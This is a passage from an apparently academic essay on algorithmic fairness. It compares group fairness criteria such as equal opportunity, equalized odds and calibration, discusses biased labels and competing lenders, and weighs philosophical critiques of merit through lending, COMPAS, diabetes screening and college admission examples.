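With a single cut-off of 50%, the lender accepts 91 of the reliable borrowers in A and 44 in B. With cut-offs of 60% for A and 40% for B, it accepts 80 reliable borrowers in each group, which satisfies equal opportunity. But it also refuses 20 people with a 55% chance of repaying and accepts 80 people with a 45% chance, which creates 1,600 expected-merit reversals.

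In this example, the reversals make little difference to the lender. If it made the same 235 loans in order of score instead of using separate cut-offs, it would reach 162 reliable borrowers instead of 160, but 91 of them would be in A and 71 in B. Someone who cares about the chances of reliable borrowers in B might gladly accept reaching two fewer overall, but the 20 people refused despite a 55% chance of repaying would have reason to object.

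The losses were larger in Broward County. Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained their own model on 3,377 defendants and compared ways of choosing 30% of them to detain. Here, reoffending means being arrested for a violent crime within two years.

| Requirement | Detainees whom a single cut-off would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
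| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

These rules release a higher-risk person for every lower-risk person they detain. But the single cut-off detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it detains 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

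Equalized odds can also create expected-merit reversals within a group. One cut-off per group may not be enough to equalise both error rates, so Hardt and colleagues sometimes use two cut-offs and a lottery. For example, a lender might accept everyone in a group with a chance of repaying above 60%, refuse everyone below 40% and toss a coin for the rest. Someone with a 45% chance can then get a loan while someone from the same group with a 55% chance does not.

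Equalized odds also gives the decision maker a reason to improve its predictions. A lender that satisfies it can do only as well overall as it does for the group whose repayment it predicts least accurately, so better data about that group would improve its results for everyone.

### When a constraint makes decisions more accurate

The lender's scores were correct, so the constraint could only make its decisions less accurate. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies the opposite case, where biased records cause errors in the model's predictions and a fairness constraint corrects them.

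Suppose a firm has records of 3,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B. Half of each group look promising. Of the promising people, 80% are qualified, compared with 20% of the others. The most accurate rule therefore accepts the promising half of each group. But supervisors have wrongly recorded half of B's qualified members as unqualified. Of the 500 promising people in B, 400 are qualified, but only 200 are recorded as qualified. A model trained to make as few errors as possible on these records will reject everyone in B.

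| Rule | Errors according to the records | True errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the promising half of each group | 950 | 800 |
| Accept only the promising half of A | 850 | 1,100 |
| Reject everyone | 1,750 | 2,000 |

An equal-opportunity constraint forbids rejecting everyone in group B while accepting 80% of group A's qualified members. The model could reject all of B only by rejecting all of A too, which would cause far more errors. The most accurate rule satisfies the constraint even on the biased records, because it accepts 80% of both the truly qualified people in B (400 of 500) and those recorded as qualified (200 of 250). The model therefore learns the right rule without anyone having to estimate the supervisors' bias.

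For bias of this kind, Blum and Stangl prove that the constraint recovers the most accurate rule if

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

Here *r* is group B's share of the population, η is the error rate of the most accurate rule, and ν is the share of B's qualified members with wrong labels. In the example, the left side of the condition is 0.40. If B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below a third, the condition holds for any ν below 100%, because group A has enough correct records to outweigh the errors about B.

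Other remedies work less often. On the biased records, the most accurate rule appears to have a false positive rate of 20% in group A and 40% in group B, so it would violate equalized odds. Demographic parity can fail when qualified people are missing from the data. If half of group B is qualified and half of its qualified members are missing, a rule that accepts exactly the qualified will select only a third of the group B members in the data.

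Reweighting would also work in the firm's case, by counting each positive record in B three times. But it relies on the gap between the groups' totals, where two biases can cancel out. If unqualified members of B are missing from the records and qualified ones are mislabeled, the totals may look correct even though the records are wrong.

The guarantee for equal opportunity depends on strong assumptions. The groups must have equal base rates, the best rule must be equally accurate for both, and the wrong labels must fall at random on B's qualified members. The proof also assumes unlimited data and correct records for group A. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal base rates may be unrealistic, but cite evidence that some offences are about equally common across groups whose arrest rates differ greatly. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends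 the result to any data distribution for which the most accurate classifier is fair and robust, provided the bias meets certain conditions.

The same constraint can therefore create reversals in one setting and remove them in another. The lender needed separate cut-offs because its groups really differed in merit, whereas the firm's groups differed only in its records. A decision maker needs evidence about merit from outside the training labels to know which case applies.

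### When groups end up worse off

Equal rates can harm people in every group, as Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) show in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*. They estimated diabetes risk from survey data on 18,000 American adults. Merit here is the need for screening. Earlier research suggests that the benefits of screening outweigh drawbacks such as time off work only for patients whose risk is above 1.5%.

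A risk cut-off of 1.5% would screen 76% of white patients and 93% of Asian patients. To screen 85% of each group, doctors would have to lower the cut-off to about 1% for white patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. They would then screen a white patient with a 1.2% risk, who would be better off unscreened, but not an Asian patient with a 2% risk, who would benefit from screening.

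Equalizing false negative rates leads to almost the same cut-offs. With the single cut-off, doctors would miss diabetes in 1.7% of the white patients who have it and less than 0.1% of the Asian patients who do. Cut-offs of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would make both rates 0.7%. Nobody gains a place from these reversals, because there is enough screening for everyone who needs it.

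Leaving race out of the model would not help either. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that a model without race and ethnicity underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. As a result, almost 14% of Asian patients would miss a useful screening, and about 9% of white patients would get one that was not worthwhile.

The argument is weaker when resources are scarce. In a simulation by the same researchers, a city has $10,000 to spend on rides to court, and Black residents tend to live farther from the court. Spending the money to maximise attendance brings 730 more people to court, and about 30% of the rides go to Black residents. Giving Black residents half of the rides brings 710 more people. A city could reasonably accept 20 more missed appearances in exchange for a more equal distribution of rides.

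Critics call it levelling down when a rule achieves equality by making one or both groups worse off. Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, work out when this happens even with the best possible classifier. They measure a group's outcome by the rate that the criterion equalises, such as its selection rate or true positive rate. If the decision maker can use group membership, the lower group's rate never falls and the higher group's rate never rises. But a smaller share of the people accepted from the lower-rate group are then qualified. In lending, this can mean more defaults and more damaged credit records.

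This result is consistent with the diabetes example, where the doctors also used race. White patients, who had the lower screening rate, got more screening, which is a gain by this measure. But the extra screening went to people who were better off without it.

Both groups can lose if the decision maker cannot use group membership, as in American lending, where the law forbids decisions based on race or sex. Suppose a lender can distinguish only three types of applicant, and each group has 1,000 members:

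| Type | Group A | Group B | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 80% |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | 52% |
| 3 | 300 | 600 | 10% |

With a cut-off of 50%, the lender accepts types 1 and 2, which make up 70% of A and 40% of B. To equalise the selection rates, it could also accept type 3, but most of those applicants would default. Refusing type 2 costs the lender much less and gives both groups a selection rate of 30%. The constraint was meant to help group B, yet 100 of its members are now refused loans because they resemble typical members of A. Yang and colleagues call such people masked candidates. With other populations, a constraint can instead raise both groups' rates, so a lender has to examine its own applicants to find out which effect it would have.

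### Fair lenders in an unfair market

The market as a whole may violate equal opportunity even if every lender satisfies it. In *Fairness under Competition*, Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz (2025) consider borrowers who need one loan and can get it from either of two lenders. Suppose each lender wrongly refuses 10% of reliable borrowers in both groups. For group A, the lenders have separate data and make independent mistakes, so only 1% of reliable borrowers get no loan. For group B, neither lender has enough data, so both buy the same model from another company and refuse the same people. As a result, 10% of reliable borrowers in group B get no loan.

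In general, the gap between the groups is

σ₁σ₂ |ρ(A) − ρ(B)|,

where ρ is the correlation between the two lenders' decisions about a group's reliable borrowers. For a lender with a false negative rate of β, σ is √(β(1 − β)). In the example, the correlations are 0 and 1, so the gap is 0.1 × 0.9, or nine percentage points.

A gap of the same size arises if both lenders serve everyone in A but each serves a different half of B, because borrowers in B get only one chance at a loan. The size of the gap also depends on how much borrowers value a second offer. If it is worth as much as the first, the gap caused by correlated decisions disappears, because both groups get the same average number of offers.

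Making each lender fairer can make the market as a whole less fair. Gradwohl and colleagues tested this with records of about 890,000 loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform. The records contained no demographic data, so the researchers compared borrowers with and without a mortgage. In three experiments, two simulated lenders competed for the same borrowers. When the lenders trained their models on 300 records, adjusting both models for equal opportunity widened the market's gap between the two groups in nearly 80% of runs. With 100,000 records, the gap widened in 16% to 30% of runs.

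These figures measure how often the gap grew, but not by how much. In one run reported in detail, it rose from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points. The experiments therefore show that the problem is common, especially with little data, but not that it is large.

### Measuring fairness with faulty labels

Apart from demographic parity, all these criteria compare decisions or scores with labels, so faulty labels can make a fair system look unfair. Consider again the firm that accepts the promising half of each group, while half of B's qualified members have wrong labels:

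| | Group A | Group B, true | Group B, by the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| PPV | 80% | 80% | 40% |

An auditor who trusted the records would think that the firm was favouring group B and might tell it to be stricter with B's applicants. The recorded true positive rate is correct only because the wrong labels occurred at random. If all 250 wrong labels had belonged to promising people, that rate would be 60% in B, and the firm would seem to violate equal opportunity too.

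Faulty labels can also make an unfair system look fair. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was well calibrated for both races when checked against spending, but not when checked against illness.

The same problem affects both sides of the COMPAS dispute. Chouldechova warns that the data record only the reoffending that the authorities learned of. According to FBI figures for 2015, the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If they catch offenders from one group more often than from another, the published error rates, the calibration results and the base rates of 51% and 39% could all be misleading.

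Even if the labels were correct, a test that uses only groups, outcomes and scores could miss differences that matter for fairness. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases with the same statistical relations between these three variables. In one, the most accurate score uses group membership, or a stand-in such as the language spoken at home, as a shortcut. In the other, it uses only wealth, which directly affects whether people can repay a loan. Many people would object only to the first score, but no such test can tell the two apart. An auditor also has to find out what the features mean and how they affect the outcome.

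### The criteria side by side

The table compares the group criteria with the main rules from earlier sections, assuming that the evidence about merit is imperfect.

| Criterion | What one needs to know | What it guarantees | Reversals it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by expected merit | Each candidate's expected merit | Nobody loses a place to someone with lower expected merit | Realised reversals only |
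| Meritocratic fairness while learning | Results of past choices, with reliable margins of error | With high probability, no option has a better chance than one with a higher true average | Both kinds, when a lottery picks the weaker option |
| φ-fairness | The posterior merit distribution | A chance of a top place of at least φ times the chance of deserving it | Both kinds, through the lottery |
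| Individual fairness | How similar any two candidates are for the task | Similar candidates have similar chances | Both kinds, since it does not say whose chance should be higher |
| Monotonic fairness | Which inputs are better when higher | A higher input never lowers a score | Both kinds, if scores do not follow merit |
| Equal-Opportunity Ranking | Calibrated probabilities for each group | Nearly the same share of each group's qualified members in every top *k* | Realised reversals anywhere; expected-merit reversals between groups only |
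| Calibration within groups | True merit at each score, by group | A score means the same chance of being qualified in each group | Both kinds, since it does not restrict decisions |
| Predictive parity | True merit of accepted candidates, by group | Accepted candidates are equally likely to be qualified in each group | Both kinds, within and between groups |
| Demographic parity | Group membership and decisions | Equal selection rates | Both kinds, within and between groups |
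| Equal opportunity | True merit of accepted and rejected candidates, by group | Qualified people have the same average chance in each group | Both kinds, within and between groups |
| Equalized odds | The same as for equal opportunity | Qualified people have the same average chance in each group, and so do unqualified people | Both kinds, but realised reversals between groups are equally common in each direction |

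## Whether merit is the right standard of fairness

Most of the rules so far assume that merit should decide who gets what. One can set out the case for this assumption in four steps:

1. The outcome has a legitimate purpose, such as getting work done or treating illness.
2. Candidates differ in how well they would serve that purpose, or in how much they need what is on offer.
3. These differences justify giving candidates different outcomes.
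4. It is therefore unfair to give a candidate with more merit a worse outcome than one with less.

The argument has wide appeal, though every step of it can be challenged. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan cites studies that found support for meritocratic ideas across the political spectrum, and suggests that rewarding merit also tends to be efficient, according to a review of his book *Justice and the Meritocratic State* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

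### Testing the premises

Some purposes may not be legitimate, however accurately a system serves them. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) asks whether courts could justly use COMPAS even if its scores had no racial disparities. Some critics think not, because detaining people for crimes they have not committed fails to respect them as responsible agents. If these critics are right, detaining the riskiest defendants first does not make the detention fair. Narayanan also cites a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between spending time in jail and being the victim of a crime. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify even a short detention, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk.

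A decision maker can also define a legitimate purpose too narrowly. In an example from Kasy, a company promotes the employees it expects to add most to profits. Its algorithm passes over two Black employees, Lakisha and Jamal, because it predicts that Lakisha is more likely to have children and Jamal to look after elderly relatives. Caring for family could make them less available outside regular hours. If merit means profit, the algorithm is not giving worse outcomes to people with more merit.

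Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, uses a stricter definition from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which merit consists of the qualities that serve the purpose that justifies having unequal positions. By this definition, the company could not count availability in the evening as merit just because it is profitable. The company would have to explain why the senior job should depend on being available then.

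The second premise is hard to deny, but it doesn't specify which differences matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) describes two applicants to a widget factory. Daryl is faster, more careful and more skilled than John, but the factory is full of racists who dislike Daryl's race, so Daryl would make fewer widgets per hour there than John. Which hire is a reversal depends on whether merit means skill, which Daryl has more of, or output, which would be higher for John. A model trained on the factory's production records would favour John.

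The third premise has two main defences, and each has a weakness. The first is that people deserve rewards for their merit. But a runner who narrowly wins after a ten-second head start is slower than the runner-up. Similarly, an applicant whose merit comes from a rich family's advantages may not deserve the job in the way that an applicant who worked for it does. Many meritocrats therefore also demand equal opportunity before the competition begins. The second defence is that choosing by merit has good results, but this gives no reason to choose by merit when another method would have better results.

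Fairness sometimes also means ignoring real differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of airports, which scan everyone's bags although some passengers pose more risk than others. This is a good objection to always requiring different outcomes for different merit, but a ban on reversals would still allow equal screening, because no passenger gets a worse outcome than a riskier one.

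The conclusion also assumes that nothing could justify giving less to the candidate with more merit. This does not follow from the claim that merit justifies giving that candidate more. Broome's weighted lottery, for example, sometimes gives the good to the person with the weaker claim. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that fairness requires giving the good to the person with the strongest claim. Even if giving less to the candidate with more merit is always unfair, it could sometimes be the best choice overall.

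### Fairness, inequality and power

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, make three objections to the leading merit-based standards:

- They legitimise inequality. If an employer could predict merit perfectly and cared only about profit, its hiring decisions would satisfy predictive parity automatically, however unequal the results and wherever the differences in merit came from.
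- They look only inside the algorithm. Unequal treatment might offset inequalities that people face elsewhere, but these standards do not take that into account.
- They compare groups and ignore inequality within them.

The last objection does not apply directly to a ban on reversals, which also compares members of the same group. But such a ban restricts only who can get more, not how much more, so a firm could still pay its best worker a million dollars and its second-best almost nothing.

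Kasy and Abebe contrast fairness with two other perspectives. One concerns an algorithm's causal effect on inequality in the whole population, and the other concerns power, particularly who chooses the algorithm's objective.

One of their examples shows how fairness and equality can conflict. Half of 400 people belong to a disadvantaged group, and half of each group is qualified for a job. Members of the advantaged group already have one unit of income, the others have none, and a job adds one unit. The employer knows who is qualified. Because of a subsidy for hiring disadvantaged people, the employer hires all of them, along with the qualified members of the advantaged group. Then the subsidy ends.

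| | With the subsidy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hired from the disadvantaged group | 200 | 100 |
| Hired from the advantaged group | 100 | 100 |
| Share of hires who are qualified, disadvantaged group | 50% | 100% |
| Share of hires who are qualified, advantaged group | 100% | 100% |
| People with 0, 1 and 2 units of income | 0, 300 and 100 | 100, 200 and 100 |
| Variance of income | 0.19 | 0.50 |

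Ending the subsidy achieves predictive parity but makes incomes more unequal. It also leaves 100 people without a job and gives nobody a new one.

However, neither policy causes a reversal, because the employer rejects only unqualified people. The conflict with merit is clearer if the number of jobs is fixed at 200. Hiring all the qualified people causes no reversals and gives a variance of 0.50. Hiring the whole disadvantaged group gives everyone exactly one unit of income, but 100 unqualified people get jobs ahead of 100 qualified ones, which makes 10,000 reversals. The employer also gets half as many qualified workers.

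Kasy and Abebe find a similar tension in the COMPAS data. They estimated how long defendants would have spent in jail under the actual scores and under two alternatives. One alternative lowered Black defendants' scores by a point and raised white defendants' by a point. The other gave the highest score to everyone who reoffended and the lowest to everyone else.

| | Adjusted for race | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
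|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending rate among those rated above 4, Black and white | 67% and 55% | 64% and 60% | 100% and 100% |
| Average days in jail, Black and white | 49 and 37 | 53 and 29 | 66 and 43 |
| Range covering the middle half of defendants | 24 days | 25 days | 60 days |

Perfect prediction would eliminate reversals in the scores, but it would more than double the spread in jail time. It would leave the racial gap in jail time at about 23 days, almost twice the gap with adjusted scores. These estimates assume that defendants with the same recorded features got different scores for reasons unrelated to their jail time, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption. People will also disagree about whether the wider spread is bad, because those who think courts should detain likely reoffenders will see much of it as what the system is meant to produce.

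To study power, Kasy and Abebe calculate how much weight a decision maker would have to give each person's welfare for its decisions to be optimal. Suppose a place on a programme costs 10 units, and the programme accepts someone who would gain 12 and refuses someone who would gain 20. These decisions are optimal only if each unit of gain has a weight above 10/12, or about 0.83, for the first person and below 10/20, or 0.5, for the second. An auditor could then ask who decided to give the first person so much more weight.

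Kasy argues that people who care about inequality should still study bias because it is one cause of unequal welfare.

### When earlier decisions create merit

The merit of today's candidates depends partly on who got places before them, and can also depend on how much they expect to gain from a place. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (2025) models candidates who decide how much effort to make before a selection. If members of one group expect to gain less from being selected, for example because they expect lower pay afterwards, they make less effort and so have less merit when the selection takes place, even if the selection itself is fair.

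*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* examines what happens when selection affects merit over many generations. The model has two groups of equal size, and each person is either a high type, with good prospects of success, or a low type. A college has places for a share α of the population, where α is less than half. It admits high types first. If there are more high types than places, it divides the places between the groups in proportion to how many high types each has. If places are left over, it divides those in proportion to how many low types each group has.

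This is the only deterministic rule that fills every place, always prefers high types and admits people of the same type at the same rate in both groups. It therefore has no reversals and satisfies equalized odds. A person who attends college becomes or remains a high type with probability *p*. Without college, low types stay low and high types usually become low. Each generation starts with the types that result from the previous one.

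On average, the groups end up equal. If α is 30% and *p* is 90%, then 27% of each group will be high types in the long run, even if the groups start at 10% and 70%. A gap shrinks because the group with fewer high types has more low types, so it gets more of the leftover places. Once the total number of high types has settled, the model's equations imply that

next generation's gap = current gap × *p*(1 − α)/(1 − α*p*).

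An old advantage lasts longer when college creates merit more reliably. With these numbers, the gap halves in about five generations. If *p* rises to 99%, halving it takes nearly fifty.

Chance also keeps creating new gaps between groups. In simulations of 100 generations with 100 people per group and college places for 10%, the largest gap averaged about half the size it would be if one group had all the high types. Chance matters much less in large populations, so this result applies more to a few prestigious fellowships than to a national university system.

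A second version of the model gives a small advantage to the group with more high types. Its members who miss out on college are slightly more likely to be high types anyway, perhaps because they know more successful people. If this adds three percentage points to their chances, with the same α of 30% and *p* of 90%, the equations give a lasting gap, with about 35% high types in one group and 20% in the other. The leading group gets about 62% of the college places. If the college had places for only 10% of people, the same advantage would eventually shut the other group out completely.

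A richer simulation, in which ability varies continuously, gave similar results. In the long run, two groups of 500 people shared the places almost equally without the added advantage, but the leading group got about 60% of the places when there was a small advantage.

In the model, a lasting gap between groups can arise even though the groups start out identical and the college never makes a mistake or favours anyone. Such a gap is therefore not proof of reversals, and preventing reversals is not enough to prevent it. The model is deliberately simple, so the size of its gaps is not a forecast. It assumes that whichever group is ahead gets an advantage the other does not, but real societies may also have forces that work against the leading group.

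### Accurate decisions that preserve disadvantage

Eidelson similarly argues that if some groups in existing societies have worse schools and fewer opportunities, their members will on average be less qualified, and an accurate algorithm will select fewer of them. This would happen even if the decision maker knew exactly who would perform best. Imperfect predictions tend to widen the gap, because strong candidates from disadvantaged groups often have less in common with other top performers and so look less promising than they are.

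Eidelson calls inequality that follows lines such as race and sex *patterned inequality*, and argues that the pattern itself does harm. It reinforces the vicious circle Arrow described, in which employers' low expectations of a group come true. When social networks are segregated, one person's lost opportunity also hurts friends and relatives. Stigma can make the rest of society less willing to help. A society with as much inequality but no such pattern would not have these problems.

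Eidelson's objection concerns effects on society, so it can hold even if no one was treated unfairly. Someone could therefore agree that hiring a less qualified person is unfair to the one passed over, and still think it justified because it helps break a pattern of inequality. But this depends on whether the policy actually has that effect. If a bank relaxed its lending criteria and many of the new borrowers lost their homes, the stricter criteria might do more to reduce patterned inequality, even though they produced a larger gap in lending.

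The legal scholar Deborah Hellman locates the wrong in how the individual is treated. *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2023) argues that a decision based on accurate data can compound an earlier injustice, and that better data will not solve this. In one of Hellman's examples, which Eidelson discusses, a state refuses a prisoner early release because having suffered child abuse predicts reoffending, and so uses a wrong done to the prisoner as a reason to treat them worse.

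Eidelson replies with a variation in which the state uses a personality test that predicts violence, and a prisoner fails it because of childhood abuse. The state would use the same test in a world without child abuse, so Eidelson thinks it owes this prisoner only what it owes others who are equally badly off, equally responsible for their situation and equally dangerous. Hellman still sees a wrong in such cases. If Hellman is right, a fair decision sometimes requires knowing why candidates have the merit they do, which a ranking by merit alone can't take into account.

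Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) object to the procedure itself. In *Proceed with Caution*, they argue that it is unjust to rely on algorithmic systems against a background of structural injustice.

### From the algorithm to its effects

Narayanan doubts that studying an algorithm's statistical properties can teach us much about justice, because its effects depend on the institution that uses it. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. According to the study Narayanan cites, this happened because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient in response to the scores than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. Within the same county, releases rose about equally for both races. An audit of the scores alone would have missed the cause of the gap.

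An audit of one system also cannot show which applicants have to face such systems. Employers use automated video interviews and personality games mostly for low-paid work, such as shop and call-centre jobs. Narayanan thinks it demeans applicants to have to perform for a machine that may not measure anything relevant. In one test, a video interview tool scored the same candidate much higher after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A firm could remove every difference between men's and women's scores without changing who faces these tools or whether they measure anything relevant.

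Narayanan also thinks some disputes need a political answer. In 2016, Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost and efficiency. Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in one of them. Narayanan considers this unjust because it perpetuates old inequalities, but thinks the public, not scholars, should decide how much a company must do about them.

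Counting reversals at a different stage would address part of this criticism. In Kentucky, researchers could compare the defendants whom judges released with those they detained, instead of comparing scores. This would take the judges' behaviour into account, but would still miss harms such as a humiliating interview.

### What a better definition of merit can fix

Some of these objections are about how decision makers define merit. The company that passed over Lakisha and Jamal could stop counting evening availability, and the widget factory could judge applicants by skill instead of output. The objection that merit serves only the decision maker's interests is also weaker when merit means need. Ranking patients by illness instead of spending, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, served the sickest patients better but predicted the hospital's costs less accurately.

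One could go further and define merit as the amount a person would gain from the outcome, with more weight on gains to people who are worse off. Selecting the people with the most merit in this sense can then be the best policy for welfare, which is Kasy and Abebe's concern. In the example with 200 jobs, everyone gains the same amount from a job, so the poorer group has more merit. Hiring all of its members would create no reversals, while hiring the most productive people would create 10,000.

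Counting need as merit keeps the rule that people with more merit should not get worse outcomes, but the rule loses part of its original appeal, since few people think that being poor is an achievement that deserves a job. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin once wrote that if being Black enabled a doctor to do a particular job better, it was to that extent merit. He later withdrew the claim, saying that a quality can help an institution reach its goals without being a merit. Whether or not need is called merit, someone still has to decide how much weight to give it relative to productivity.

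An explicit definition at least gives people something to dispute. Narayanan notes that officials traditionally settle values and policies together and rarely state the values on their own, whereas an algorithm needs a stated goal. But stating a goal in code does not ensure public debate. Narayanan argues that, with little public awareness, organ transplant algorithms prioritised maximising benefits over other values, such as whether some patients are more deserving.

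Stating the goal first can also be difficult. Narayanan cites the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that people often discover how they rank their values only by choosing between specific policies. A hospital could therefore try several definitions of need on past patients, show the public whom each would have selected, and choose one before new patients apply.

People who reject merit as the standard still face such choices. Kasy and Abebe write that before an audit of inequality can begin, someone has to choose which outcomes matter, how to measure inequality, and whether to count only the applicants or the whole country. Even then, the goal of reducing inequality may not determine which of two equally poor applicants should get the last place. A hospital with one bed left needs some way to choose a patient, even if it chooses by lot.

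Other objections would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition of merit and could measure it perfectly. If it is wrong to detain people for future crimes, better estimates of their risk will not make it right. In the model of college admissions, the college already knows everyone's type, and only changes such as more places or better prospects for those it rejects could narrow the lasting gap. Eidelson's objection also applies even if the decision maker knows exactly who would do the best work. Answering it requires comparing the harm to the people passed over with the benefits of changing who holds good positions.
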